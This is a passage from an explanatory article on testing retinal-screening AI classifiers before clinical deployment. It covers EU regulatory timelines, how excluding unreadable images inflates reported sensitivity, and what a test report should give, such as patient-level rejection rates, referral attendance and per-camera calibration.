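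These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, manufacturers still have to meet the EU's existing rules on medical devices.

Neither Article 15 nor the FDA's conditions for retinal software set a maximum share of rejected images or a level of blur that a classifier must tolerate. A manufacturer can therefore meet the general requirements with a test that gives little evidence of how the classifier will perform in a particular clinic.

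### What a test before deployment should report

In the most informative test, clinic staff use the clinic's own cameras to photograph every patient who arrives during a set period. If researchers leave out people who are hard to photograph, they make both the classifier and the quality check look better.

In *Sensitivity and specificity of automated analysis of single-field non-mydriatic fundus photographs*, Bawankar, Shanbhag and colleagues (2017) tested a Bosch algorithm for diabetic retinopathy on 564 people in India and reported a sensitivity of 91%. That figure leaves out the 44 of 1,128 images (3.9%) that the algorithm could not read. The trial had already excluded people whose pupils were too small or whose eyes were too cloudy for good photographs, so the share of unreadable images would probably be higher in ordinary screening.

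The algorithm rejected the images of both eyes for only four people. Even if all four were missed cases, sensitivity would fall only to 89%. But another 36 people had one unreadable eye, and Bawankar and colleagues counted them using the other eye alone. They acknowledge that the unreadable eye might have had early disease.

A report should therefore give the share of patients, as well as images, without a usable result, along with how many retakes succeeded and how many referred patients attended. It should give sensitivity both for the images the classifier accepted and for everyone who came to be tested. In the invented referral example, sensitivity on accepted images is 90%, but if only half of the referred patients attend, the clinic finds 82 of the 100 cases. Rejecting more images could raise sensitivity on accepted images while lowering it for everyone tested.

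Testers also need a diagnosis for the patients whose images failed, for instance from a specialist's examination. Without one, they cannot tell whether these patients were sicker or whether the classifier would have been right about them. If testers also run the classifier on the rejected images, without using its answers for care, they can measure its sensitivity on poor images, which determines the break-even attendance.

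That sensitivity is hard to measure precisely. With 20 sick patients who have poor images, a result of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 10 points takes about 92 such patients, which means imaging about 4,600 people at the rates in the example. Testing the classifier on clear local images with simulated blur and noise can provide earlier evidence, as long as the report keeps these results separate from those on real poor images.

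The test should use the threshold the clinic will use, because a change of scanner can shift the balance between sensitivity and specificity without changing the AUC. The report should give sensitivity, specificity and calibration for each camera and level of image quality. The clinic also needs to keep counting rejected images after the test, since a sudden rise may be the first sign of a dirty lens or an untrained operator.
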